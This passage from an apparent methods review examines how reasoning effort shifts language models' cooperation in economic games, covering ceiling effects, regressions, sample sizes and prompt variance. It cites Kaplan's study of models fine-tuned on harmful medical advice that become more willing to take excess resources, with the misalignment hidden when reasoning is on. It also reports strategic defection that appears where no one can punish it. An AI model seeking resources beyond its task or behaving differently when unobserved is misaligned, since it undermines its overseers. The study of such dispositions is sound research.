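Suppose model A had started at 95% in the game where giving pays. Reasoning could then raise its giving by at most 5 points. If it did, and giving still fell from 60% to 30% in the other game, the payoff-sensitive part would be (5 − (−30)) / 2 = 17.5 and the general shift would be (5 − 30) / 2 = −12.5. An experimenter might conclude that reasoning had made A less willing to give, when the shift was negative only because giving could not rise above 100%.

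Such ceilings occurred in *The Memory Curse* (2026), where Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout, without reasoning, cooperated in at least 99.9% of prisoner's dilemma choices at every history length. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate ranged from 99% with a short history to 25% with the longest, so the same game can have a ceiling for one model but not for another.

Reasoning can also push a model's score so close to the ceiling that further improvement would barely show. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful. He then asked each version questions such as whether it would take more resources than its task needed. The version trained only on correct advice declined 84% of the time without reasoning and 97% of the time with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

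If any of the four rates is above about 95% or below about 5%, the experimenter should report the rates and treat the split as unreliable. Changing the returns and rerunning the test is better than trying to correct the figures.

### The same split as a regression

A regression estimates both parts at once and gives their margins of error. Each run counts as 1 if the model gives and 0 if it keeps. Effort is 0 for low and 1 for high, and payoff is −1 for the return of 0.5 and +1 for the return of 1.5. The equation is:

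giving = aₘ + b × effort + c × payoff + k × (effort × payoff)

The intercept aₘ is model m's average giving at low effort. Because each model has its own intercept, permanent differences between models, including those from training, don't affect the estimated effect of effort. The effort term b is the general shift. The payoff term c is half the gap between the two games at low effort, which is zero for all three invented models. The interaction k is the payoff-sensitive part, which is how much extra reasoning moves giving toward the better payoff.

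Fitting the equation to model A alone gives an intercept of 60, an interaction coefficient of 30 and zero for every other coefficient. At high effort, the equation predicts 60 − 30 = 30% in the first game and 60 + 30 = 90% in the second.

Giving each model its own intercept doesn't account for models that respond differently to reasoning. If the experimenter pools A, B and C with equal numbers of runs, b is −10 and k is 10. The regression then predicts that at high effort every model will give 40% of the time in the first game and 60% in the second, and none of them does. The experimenter should estimate b and k for each model before reporting an average.

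Many researchers would use logistic regression, which works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of giving divided by the chance of keeping. Using log-odds keeps predictions between 0% and 100%, but it changes the split. A's rise from 60% to 90% is 1.79 in log-odds and its fall from 60% to 30% is 1.25, so A has a small positive general shift on this scale. The experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the results and report the four percentages whichever scale is used. With three or more levels of effort, a separate term for each level avoids assuming that giving changes in a straight line as effort increases.

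### Comparing assigned effort instead of tokens used

Comparing runs by how many reasoning tokens the model wrote can make reasoning seem to have an effect when it has none, because a model may write more when a choice is difficult.

Suppose model B finds half its decisions easy and half difficult:

| Model B's decisions | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 50 tokens, gives 80% | 200 tokens, gives 80% |
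| Difficult half | 300 tokens, gives 40% | 2,000 tokens, gives 40% |

Comparing the columns correctly shows that effort has no effect, since B gives 60% of the time at each level. Splitting the runs at 250 tokens instead would put all the easy decisions in one group and all the difficult ones in the other, so giving would seem to fall from 80% to 40% with longer reasoning.

The main comparison should therefore be an intention-to-treat estimate, which also avoids the exclusion bias of the human studies. Kaplan met a version of that bias in his main experiments, where he discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again. In those experiments, the model trained on 75% harmful advice looked about 1 point worse than the one trained on correct advice, a difference that could be chance. When he cut reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and kept the answers, the gap was about 4 points and statistically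 detectable. The token limits also differed between the two experiments, so the discarded replies may not account for the whole change.

As in the human studies, this estimate understates the effect of reasoning if the setting often fails to change how much the model reasons. Dividing by the compliance rate, as Rand did, corrects for this only if the setting affects giving solely by making the model reason. Effort settings can have other effects, so the corrected estimate should be a secondary result.

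### How many runs the test needs

The number of runs depends on the smallest difference that the experimenter wants to detect. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the usual formula for comparing two proportions:

runs per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two giving rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For 60% against 50%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385 runs per condition. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) uses a slightly different version that gives 388.

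Detecting Model A's drop from 60% to 30% would require 40 runs per condition, while detecting a drop from 60% to 55% would require about 1,530. With the 100 runs per condition that Li and Shirado used, an experimenter starting from 60% could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

The payoff-sensitive part needs fewer runs in each condition because all four conditions contribute to it. If giving moved from 60% to 50% in one game and to 70% in the other, about 185 runs in each condition would be enough. Showing that one model's payoff-sensitive part is 10 points larger than another's takes about twice as many runs. A significant effect in one model and a non-significant one in the other are not enough to show that the models differ, because the difference between the two effects may be due to chance.

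A finding of no effect also needs a margin. With 385 runs in each condition, the 90% confidence interval around model B's payoff-sensitive part would extend about 4 points either side of zero. The experimenter could then say that any such effect is probably smaller than 4 points, which is more informative than "not significant". Kaplan reports his null results this way. He also sampled every version twice under identical conditions to see how much the results vary when the model is unchanged, and the two readings typically differed by about 3 points.

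Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against reducing noise by lowering the model's sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token, because this can change the quantity being measured. Suppose each model, at a temperature of zero, always made the choice it had previously made most often. In low-effort runs, Model A would give 100% of the time in both games. In high-effort runs, it would give 0% of the time in the first game and 100% in the second. Its general shift would go from 0 to −50 points, even though the model had not changed.

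### Why repeated runs don't replace varied prompts

The figure of 385 assumes that the runs are independent, but 385 answers to one prompt are independent evidence only about that prompt. If the prompt's wording happens to make reasoning look selfish, more runs will make the estimate more precise but won't remove that bias.

Miller separates the two sources of error. In a comparison that uses the same n prompts at both effort levels, with K runs of each, the variance of the estimated change is:

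(ω² + σ²_low / K + σ²_high / K) / n

The first term, ω², measures how much the true effect of effort varies from prompt to prompt. The other two measure the randomness of the model's answers at each effort level. Raising K shrinks only the last two terms, while adding prompts shrinks all three.

Suppose the effect of effort varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the experimenter can afford 385 runs at each level:

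| Prompts | Runs of each prompt per effort level | Standard error of the average change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 15.4 points |
| 7 | 55 | 6.7 points |
| 35 | 11 | 4.4 points |
| 77 | 5 | 4.0 points |

Treating all the runs as independent would give about 3.6 points in every row. To detect a 10-point effect with 80% power, this experiment would need about 95 prompts with five runs each.

Wording affects some behaviours more than others. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variation in the originality of models' ideas to the prompt, but only 4% of the variation in how many ideas they produce. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions to models that grade other models' work, without changing the meaning, and some rewordings reversed which model scored higher. Averaging over several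 prompts made the results more stable. Neither study measured giving, so an experimenter needs a trial run to estimate ω² for these games.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) combines several equivalent instructions for its dictator game with every whole-dollar stake from $5 to $15. A public goods test could usefully follow this template, varying the endowment, the story and the order of the options while keeping the return per token fixed.

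Close paraphrases don't count as fully separate prompts. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, with six paraphrases of each, and treated them as 30 independent units instead of 180. Similarity between the paraphrases made the variance of some comparisons up to three times as large. In one reading test that Miller analysed, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one, which treats every question as independent. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, calculates standard errors that allow for such groups of related questions.

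### The group as the unit in repeated games

Four players make 40 choices over ten rounds, but these choices are not independent, because each player sees what the others did in earlier rounds. One early free-rider can lower everyone's later contributions. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* suggests this as a reason cooperation collapsed faster in Vietnamese than in English, although it began at 40% to 60% in both languages. If free-riding starts early by chance in a few groups, hundreds of choices can change together.

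Naqvi and colleagues say that the unit of analysis must match the unit of randomisation. If the experimenter assigns whole groups to low or high effort, the analysis should use one contribution rate per group. Their correction for clusters multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of choices in a group and ICC is the correlation between choices in the same group. With 40 choices and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 12.7. The 4,000 choices from 100 groups would then be equivalent to about 315 independent ones. A study that needed 385 independent runs would need about 123 groups at each level of effort.

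The same applies to two-player games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports 826,990 decisions from 51,906 trials, and the number of trials better indicates how much independent evidence it has.

### Which number to call the disposition

At a return of 0.5, model A gives 60% of the time at low reasoning effort and 30% at high effort. Either figure, or the whole curve between them, could be the measure of its willingness to cooperate.

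The argument for testing at low effort is that it shows what the model learned to do in training, before reasoning changes its behaviour. Kaplan favours this reading. With reasoning on, his version trained on 75% harmful advice behaved almost like the version trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, it was 30 points worse, and its internal activity had moved 71% of the way to that of the version trained only on harmful advice. A test with reasoning on would have missed this change, which matters because users often shorten or turn off reasoning to save money.

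But Kaplan took those internal measurements with reasoning off, before the model had written anything, so we would expect them to agree with its immediate answers. His training examples contained no reasoning either, and he acknowledges that they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Low-effort giving also includes mistakes, which can make a model look generous as easily as uncooperative. GPT-4.1-mini wrote almost nothing about withholding information but did badly at the shared task, which *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* attributes to a lack of competence.

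High-effort giving fits the definition of a cooperative disposition better, because a model that gives after working out what it will lose does so knowingly. High-effort behaviour is also what users of a reasoning model will normally see. However, reasoning may add a goal or a habit as well as information. Kaplan found weak evidence that even meaningless text can change behaviour. When he replaced the reasoning with repeated dots, the gap between his 75% and correct-advice versions shrank from 23 to 15 points. The model's own reasoning reduced the gap to 5.

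The argument for using the whole curve is that a disposition is a pattern of behaviour across situations. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) criticise single propensity scores because they depend on the mixture of situations in the test and can confuse propensity with capability. They also point out that more of a propensity isn't always better, since both recklessness and extreme caution lead to bad bets. Their method estimates the range of a propensity that each task requires, and measures of propensity and capability together predicted behaviour better than either alone. A curve keeps the information needed for such predictions, but ranking models by their curves requires choosing which part matters most.

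Reporting the whole curve is safest. If a single number is necessary, the rate of giving at high effort in a game where giving lowers the giver's own payoff is closest to the definition used here, but only for models that respond to the payoffs. On that measure B scores 60% and A 30%, but d is 20% for both under the earlier formula, so B's extra giving could consist entirely of mistakes.

### Correcting scores from different models

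Differences in capability confound comparisons between models, and an experiment on a single model seems to offer a way to correct for them. The experimenter measures how much the model's giving changes as it gets better at calculating, then uses that slope to adjust other models' scores.

Suppose A, B and C all answer 50% of questions about the payoffs correctly at low effort and 90% at high effort. In the game with a return of 0.5, A's giving falls by 30 points as its accuracy rises by 40, a slope of −0.75 points of giving per point of accuracy. Now suppose another researcher tests A only at high effort and B only at low effort, and reports that B is twice as generous, at 60% against 30%. Adjusting A's giving rate to an accuracy of 50% adds 40 × 0.75 = 30 points, which removes the difference. The adjustment is correct because the two models do give equally often at that accuracy.

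If we use A's slope to adjust B's score to an accuracy of 90%, we predict that B will give 30% of the time, but B gives 60% of the time. The correction fails because reasoning affects A and B differently. The average slope across the three models, −0.5, wouldn't solve this. It predicts that each model will give 40% of the time at high effort, which is 10 points too high for A and C and 20 points too low for B.

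Model C has the same slope as A in this game, but the second game shows that better calculation didn't cause C's fall in giving. Using C's slope would count a habit of defecting as capability and remove that habit from the comparison.

A slope is therefore suitable for correction only if the change in giving is mostly payoff-sensitive, the models' slopes are similar, and the adjustment stays within the observed range of accuracy. The correction also assumes that skill gained from longer reasoning affects giving in the same way as skill gained from training. This is doubtful, since training can also change a model's willingness to give. If the experimenter has measured every model at several levels of effort, comparing them directly at equal accuracy is better. Borrowing a slope is useful mainly for models with only one score, but the experimenter cannot check whether the slope fits them.

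Slopes do seem to differ between real models. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, thinking eliminated Qwen3-30B's cooperation but barely changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5% of choices without thinking and 26.5% with it.

Some differences between slopes come from the scale of measurement. Allowing up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning raised the share of aligned answers by 12 points in Kaplan's correct-advice version, 29 points in the 75% harmful version and 35 points in the fully harmful one. The correct-advice version had much less room to improve. In log-odds, the rises are about 1.7, 1.9 and 1.6, close enough that one slope might fit all three. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, they are 1.2, 2.0 and 1.5, so the agreement may be partly luck. Changing the scale can't fix a correction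 that uses A's slope for B, because B's giving doesn't change with reasoning on any scale.

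## What same-model experiments have found so far

Experiments that vary how much a model reasons, without changing its weights, have had mixed results on whether reasoning lowers giving. In Li and Shirado's study, reasoning lowered giving sharply in GPT-4o and slightly in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In other experiments, more reasoning raised contributions, made little difference, or had opposite effects in different games. Most of these results come from studies that were mainly about other questions, so they lack many of the controls described above.

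### More effort and larger contributions in o3-mini

In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and decided how much to put into that group's pot. The experimenters multiplied each pot by 1.6 and divided it among the group's members. In one of the groups, members could then reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave another member one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three tokens from another member.

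All four ordinary models contributed more on average (13.7 to 18.7 tokens) than any reasoning model (5.4 to 12.6). But OpenAI's o3-mini, which the researchers ran at three effort levels, contributed more as its effort rose:

| o3-mini's effort | Average contribution | Gave 15 or more | Gave 5 or fewer | Joined the group with sanctions | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.28 | 0% | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
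| Medium | 11.07 | 11% | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| High | 12.57 | 66% | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |

o3-mini gave the least at low reasoning effort, so more reasoning does not always make a model less generous. But the experiment had no condition without reasoning, so it cannot rule out that a little reasoning lowers giving and further reasoning raises it again.

The high-effort figures come from a single run of 105 decisions (seven copies of o3-mini over 15 rounds). The copies gave at least 15 tokens in 69 decisions and 5 or fewer in 31. They also joined the group without sanctions 31 times. These may not be the same 31 decisions, but the matching totals suggest that o3-mini gave little or nothing where nobody could punish it. If it gave nothing in those 31, it gave an average of 17.8 tokens in the other 74. At low effort, it joined the group without sanctions more often, in 57% of decisions, but rarely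 gave 5 tokens or fewer.

A selfish player has good reason to behave as o3-mini seems to have done at high effort. In a group of seven, contributing 10 more tokens returns about 2.3 to the contributor, a net loss of 7.7. Three punishment tokens from other members take away 9, so a player who expects that much punishment for giving less is better off contributing. Without sanctions, a player usually earns the most by keeping the tokens. Better strategic calculation would raise contributions in the group with sanctions and lower them in the group without, so o3-mini's rising average doesn't show that it became more willing to give.

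The choice of group also changes the return per token. A copy alone in its group gets back 1.6 tokens for each one it contributes, so it gains by contributing. With a second member, the return drops to 0.8. To isolate the effect of reasoning, an experimenter would assign the groups instead of letting the model choose.

Earnings fell as contributions rose, probably because of punishment. Each punishment token destroys four tokens in total, one from the punisher and three from the target. The ratio of punishments to rewards rose from 0.22 at low effort to 0.71 at medium and 0.88 at high. At high effort, the copies earned less per round than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished.

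The prompt stated no goal but called the game a public goods game, so a model could have recognised it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues checked their results with a story-based prompt, but only for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini. The main weakness is that high effort was run only once, so all 105 decisions come from one group whose members reacted to each other. Another group might have developed differently. The rise from low to medium effort is based on five runs at each level, but it is less than 2 tokens.

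### Removing written reasoning

*The Memory Curse* compares seven open-weight models with and without written reasoning in four games. Two or three copies of a model played together for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance after each round that another would follow. The researchers varied how many earlier rounds the copies could see, from 0 to 80. They prompted the models either to reason briefly before choosing or to output only an action. Both prompts included an instruction to maximise long-run total payoff, so a model might have cooperated for selfish reasons.

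Two of the games are the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game with a return of 0.5 per token. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points, and both receive the lower claim. If the claims differ, the player who claimed less gains 2 more points and the other loses 2. Claiming 5 counts as cooperating. In this study's version of the Trust Game, both players choose at once. They earn 10 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. One of the players can earn 20 by defecting when the other cooperates.

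The most striking result is from the Trust Game with 80 visible rounds, where Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time without reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it. But the paper's summary of this comparison includes, for each model, only the game in which reasoning lowered cooperation the most. The full results for 80 visible rounds are more mixed. Each cell gives the cooperation rate without reasoning, then with it, in per cent.

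| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 100 → 100 | 70 → 46 | 67 → 100 | 10 → 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100 | 0 → 53 | 100 → 35 | 0 → 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 → 85 | 100 → 50 | 18 → 17 | 45 → 35 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 98 | 85 → 8 | 100 → 98 |
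| GPT-OSS-20B | 25 → 21 | 14 → 5 | 11 → 3 | 21 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 9 → 4 | 16 → 13 | 2 → 7 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in 17 of the 28 comparisons, made no difference in seven and raised it in four. Nine of the 17 decreases were smaller than 10 points. Cooperation fell by an average of about 10 points across all 28 comparisons, and by 47 points when only each model's most affected game is counted.

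*The Memory Curse* concludes that models have an intuitive tendency to cooperate, which reasoning can override. Gemma-3-12B doesn't fit this well, because at 80 visible rounds it never contributed to the public goods game without reasoning but contributed about half the time with it. The rise for Llama-4-Scout in the Traveler's Dilemma is weaker evidence, because each figure averages only three runs. The large spread around its 67% average implies that it cooperated almost always in two runs and almost never in the third.

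### How much history the models could see

The effect of reasoning depends heavily on how many earlier rounds the models could see. This table averages the published rates across the seven models, again without reasoning and then with it:

| Game | No visible rounds | 1 visible round | 80 visible rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 97 → 43 | 100 → 100 | 89 → 87 |
| Public goods game | 49 → 14 | 75 → 73 | 56 → 51 |
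| Traveler's Dilemma | 57 → 31 | 63 → 63 | 57 → 39 |
| Trust Game | 3 → 4 | 60 → 51 | 40 → 23 |

When the models could see no earlier rounds, reasoning lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma in all seven. Gemma-3-12B's rate fell from 99.9% to 2.7%, and the smallest fall, in Mistral-7B, was 18 percentage points. This result is more consistent than the one for 80 visible rounds, and it doesn't depend on selecting the most affected games. Cooperation showed no such fall in the Trust Game, but it was already near zero there without reasoning.

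In the prisoner's dilemma, reasoning no longer lowered cooperation when the models could see one previous round. Without reasoning, they cooperated nearly always, whether or not they could see a previous round, but with reasoning they cooperated much more when they could see one. Players who can see the last move can reward cooperation and punish defection. In this game, that makes cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player if the chance of another round is at least 50%, and here it was 99%.

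Reasoning lowered cooperation only where the players couldn't respond to each other, which better strategic calculation would explain. A weaker willingness to cooperate could also explain it, because a selfish player would still cooperate when reciprocity made it profitable. A growing habit of defecting fits the results poorly, because it should have lowered cooperation whether or not the players could respond to each other. A simpler possibility is that the model repeats whatever moves it sees, so it keeps cooperating if both players happen to cooperate in the first round.

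The condition without history is also flawed because the prompt still told each model that its partner would see its action in future rounds, although the partner was a copy that saw nothing. A model that believed the prompt had some reason to cooperate, so it's unclear whether a model that calculated correctly would do so. Some of the reasoning was also wrong. In a Trust Game example, Gemma-3-12B wrote that cooperating "guarantees a modest payoff (10 points)", but a player who cooperates gets 10 only if the partner does too.

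### What the models were reacting to

Another experiment in the study helps explain Llama-3.3-70B's 93-point fall. The researchers kept the reasoning prompt and still showed the models 80 past rounds, but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. Cooperation in the Trust Game rose from 6.9% to 97.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, from 2.2% to 87.9% for Llama-4-Scout, and from 9.5% to 84.0% for Gemma-3-12B. Mistral-7B's cooperation rose only from 34.8% to 45.4%.

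Llama-3.3-70B cooperated while reasoning when the history looked cooperative. Its low cooperation rate came largely from its reaction to earlier defections by its own copies. A few early defections could set off many later ones, so a small effect of reasoning in the first rounds could grow into a large difference over 500 rounds. To separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the history, an experimenter could give the model the same scripted history with and without reasoning and compare only its next choice.

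The content of the reasoning may matter as much as its length. In one experiment, researchers trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of reasoning about the long-term benefits of cooperation, all from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, it contributed 99.9% of the time in that game, up from 50.3% before training. Its cooperation also rose in two games outside the training examples, from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma.

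Both versions of Mistral-7B reasoned before choosing, so a model can reason and still cooperate nearly every time. But training changed the weights, so this is a between-model comparison. Of the examples that passed the researchers' filter for this style of reasoning, 98% ended in cooperation. The model may have learned from them to cooperate directly, as well as to think further ahead.

### Did the models stop reasoning?

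GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B are reasoning models, so they may have kept reasoning in hidden text when told to output only an action. *The Memory Curse* doesn't say whether they did. With 80 past rounds visible, asking for reasoning instead of only an action changed GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation by less than 6 points in every game, which we would expect if it reasoned either way. But with no past rounds visible, asking for reasoning lowered its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 94% to 42%. The safest interpretation is that the GPT-OSS results compare more reasoning with less, rather than reasoning with none.

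There is also something odd about the runs without reasoning in which models could see exactly three rounds. The table shows cooperation rates in three cases:

| Model and game | No reasoning, 2 rounds | No reasoning, 3 rounds | No reasoning, 5 rounds | Reasoning, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | 100% | 61% | 100% | 51% |
| Gemma-3-12B, public goods game | 0% | 79% | 0% | 71% |
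| Llama-4-Scout, Traveler's Dilemma | 1% | 99% | 0% | 96% |

It is hard to see why a model would change its behaviour completely at three visible rounds and change back at five. In all three cases, the unexpected figure is close to the result with reasoning. The models may have reasoned in those runs by mistake, perhaps because the researchers used the wrong prompt. Counting the tokens in each reply would have revealed this. Such a mistake wouldn't affect the figures for 0, 1 or 80 visible rounds.

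The two prompts differ in more than the amount of reasoning. The reasoning prompt included instructions to consider the rules, the past rounds and the model's "long-term objective", which could draw attention to both earlier defections and future gains. Cooperation also had the same label throughout each game, A0 in three of the games and A3 in the Traveler's Dilemma, so a preference for a label could explain some of the extreme rates in the runs without reasoning.

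### Thinking modes in ten-round games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tested two models in both a standard and a thinking mode. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5% of choices in standard mode and 26.5% in thinking mode. Claude Haiku 4.5's rates in the two modes were 39.3% and 39.8%. These differences were small compared with the range across all 25 models in the study, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

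But models in standard mode also reasoned before choosing. They could write up to 4,096 tokens, which the study collected as their reasoning, while models in thinking mode could write up to 16,384. The study therefore compares some reasoning with more reasoning, and would miss an effect that was complete after the first few sentences. In Li and Shirado's experiment, most of GPT-4o's fall in cooperation happened that early.

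The study could also have missed a modest effect. No model played more than 616 trials of the cooperation games. If both modes of Gemini 2.5 Flash played that many, and each trial counts as one independent choice, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −7 to 3 points. This interval is rough because each trial contains several related choices.

The cooperation rate is also an average across ten games, so thinking could raise cooperation in some and lower it in others without changing the average. Four of the games are prisoner's dilemmas, and three are public goods games with returns of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The others include a shared restaurant bill and a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than 60% of the players go. The bar game has no obvious cooperative choice.

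In its favour, the study labelled the options with neutral letters and shuffled their order, which Li and Shirado did not do. This may be one reason the two studies' results differ so much for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but in only 8.3% of choices in this study.

The lower rate in the ten-round games is surprising, because we might expect repetition to encourage cooperation. Uncooperative partners can't fully explain it, because Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated at most 18.5% of the time in every round, including the first, when it knew nothing about its partner. Besides the labels, possible explanations are the mixture of games, the known number of rounds and the space to reason in the visible reply. Reasoning would fit with Li and Shirado's result for the thinking version of the same model, since 8.3% is close to the 3 in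 100 they found. Whatever the cause, neither rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash itself can be taken as how much it cooperates when it doesn't reason.

### Cooperation in a known last round

The prompts in the ten-round games stated the number of rounds, so a strategic player has reason to defect in the last one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than 54% in the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time in the first round and 56.9% of the time in the tenth. People usually cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds.

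Claude Opus 4.6 also cooperated less as the end approached, but this may be entirely because of the partners it faced, and it may have ignored the fact that the game was ending. These newer models played against scripted partners, some of which defected throughout. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after a partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a partner had defected. If it behaved the same way in the last round, its cooperation rate would be 56.9% when about 59% of its partners had cooperated in the ninth round.

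This would agree with de Melo and colleagues' finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated with generous partners in the last round of every game. Gemini 3 Pro usually cooperated with cooperative partners in earlier rounds, so its drop to zero can't be due to its partners alone and was evidently a response to the end of the game.

These results compare different models, so they don't show what reasoning does. They do suggest a better test, which is to run one model with thinking on and off against a partner that always cooperates and compare the last rounds. If the model switched to defection only when thinking, it had probably worked out that its partner could no longer respond. The study's newest models played each scripted partner only once in each game, so this test would need many more trials.

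### New models that already defect in one-shot games

Recent models defected almost every time in *CoopEval* and in Kundu and colleagues' plain prisoner's dilemmas, so reasoning could hardly have lowered their cooperation further. These results therefore don't conflict with Li and Shirado's, and they don't show that reasoning has no effect on willingness to give. The older open-weight models in *The Memory Curse* started from an average cooperation rate of 97% in the prisoner's dilemma with no visible history, so there was plenty of room for reasoning to lower it.

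Selfish instructions like those in *CoopEval* can't fully explain this difference, because *The Memory Curse* also gave its models a selfish goal, and they still cooperated when they answered directly. It could come from the newer models' training, or from the mention of future rounds in the older models' prompts. Running both sets of models on the same prompts, with and without the mention of future rounds, would separate these explanations.

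Recent models differ in how often they cooperate when a game is repeated. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly every first round of the ten-round games, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round. Near-total defection in a one-shot game is therefore a poor guide to how a new model will play repeated games with the same partner.

Kundu and colleagues avoided near-total defection by telling models how similar their partner was to them. As the stated similarity rose, Gemini switched from defection to cooperation, and the switch was sharper at higher reasoning effort. More reasoning thus increased cooperation when similarity was high and reduced it when similarity was low. Better calculation would produce this pattern even in a selfish player, so the pattern is weak evidence about a model's willingness to cooperate.

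The researchers took ten samples of each decision. If a model defects in all ten, the 95% interval for its cooperation rate still extends to about 31%. Ten samples are enough to detect a complete reversal in decisions between low and high similarity, but too few to measure accurately how much more abrupt the change becomes with greater reasoning effort.

### The experiments side by side

The table includes the earlier same-model results for comparison. "Probably" means that the experimenters used different settings of one company's model but couldn't inspect its weights.

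| Study | What changed | Weights fixed? | Game | Cooperation as reasoning increased | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado, GPT-4o | Number of reasoning steps in the prompt | Probably | One-shot public goods game | Fell sharply | Cooperation was always the first option |
| Li and Shirado, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Extended thinking off or on | Yes, according to Anthropic | Three one-shot games | Fell slightly | The two modes had different training |
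| Lekeas and Stamatopoulos | Direct answer or step-by-step reasoning | Yes | 50-round prisoner's dilemma | Fell sharply in the three larger models | The prompt named the game and its equilibrium |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | o3-mini at low, medium and high effort | Probably | 15-round public goods game with optional sanctions | Rose | One run at high effort |
| *The Memory Curse* | Written reasoning forbidden or requested | Yes | Four repeated games | Usually fell or stayed the same; sometimes rose | Three runs per setting, and some models may have reasoned in both conditions |
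| *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* | Standard or thinking mode | Probably | Ten repeated games combined | Barely changed | Standard modes also wrote reasoning |
| Kundu and colleagues | Gemini's reasoning effort | Probably | One-shot prisoner's dilemma with a stated similarity | Switched more sharply as similarity rose | Ten samples per decision |
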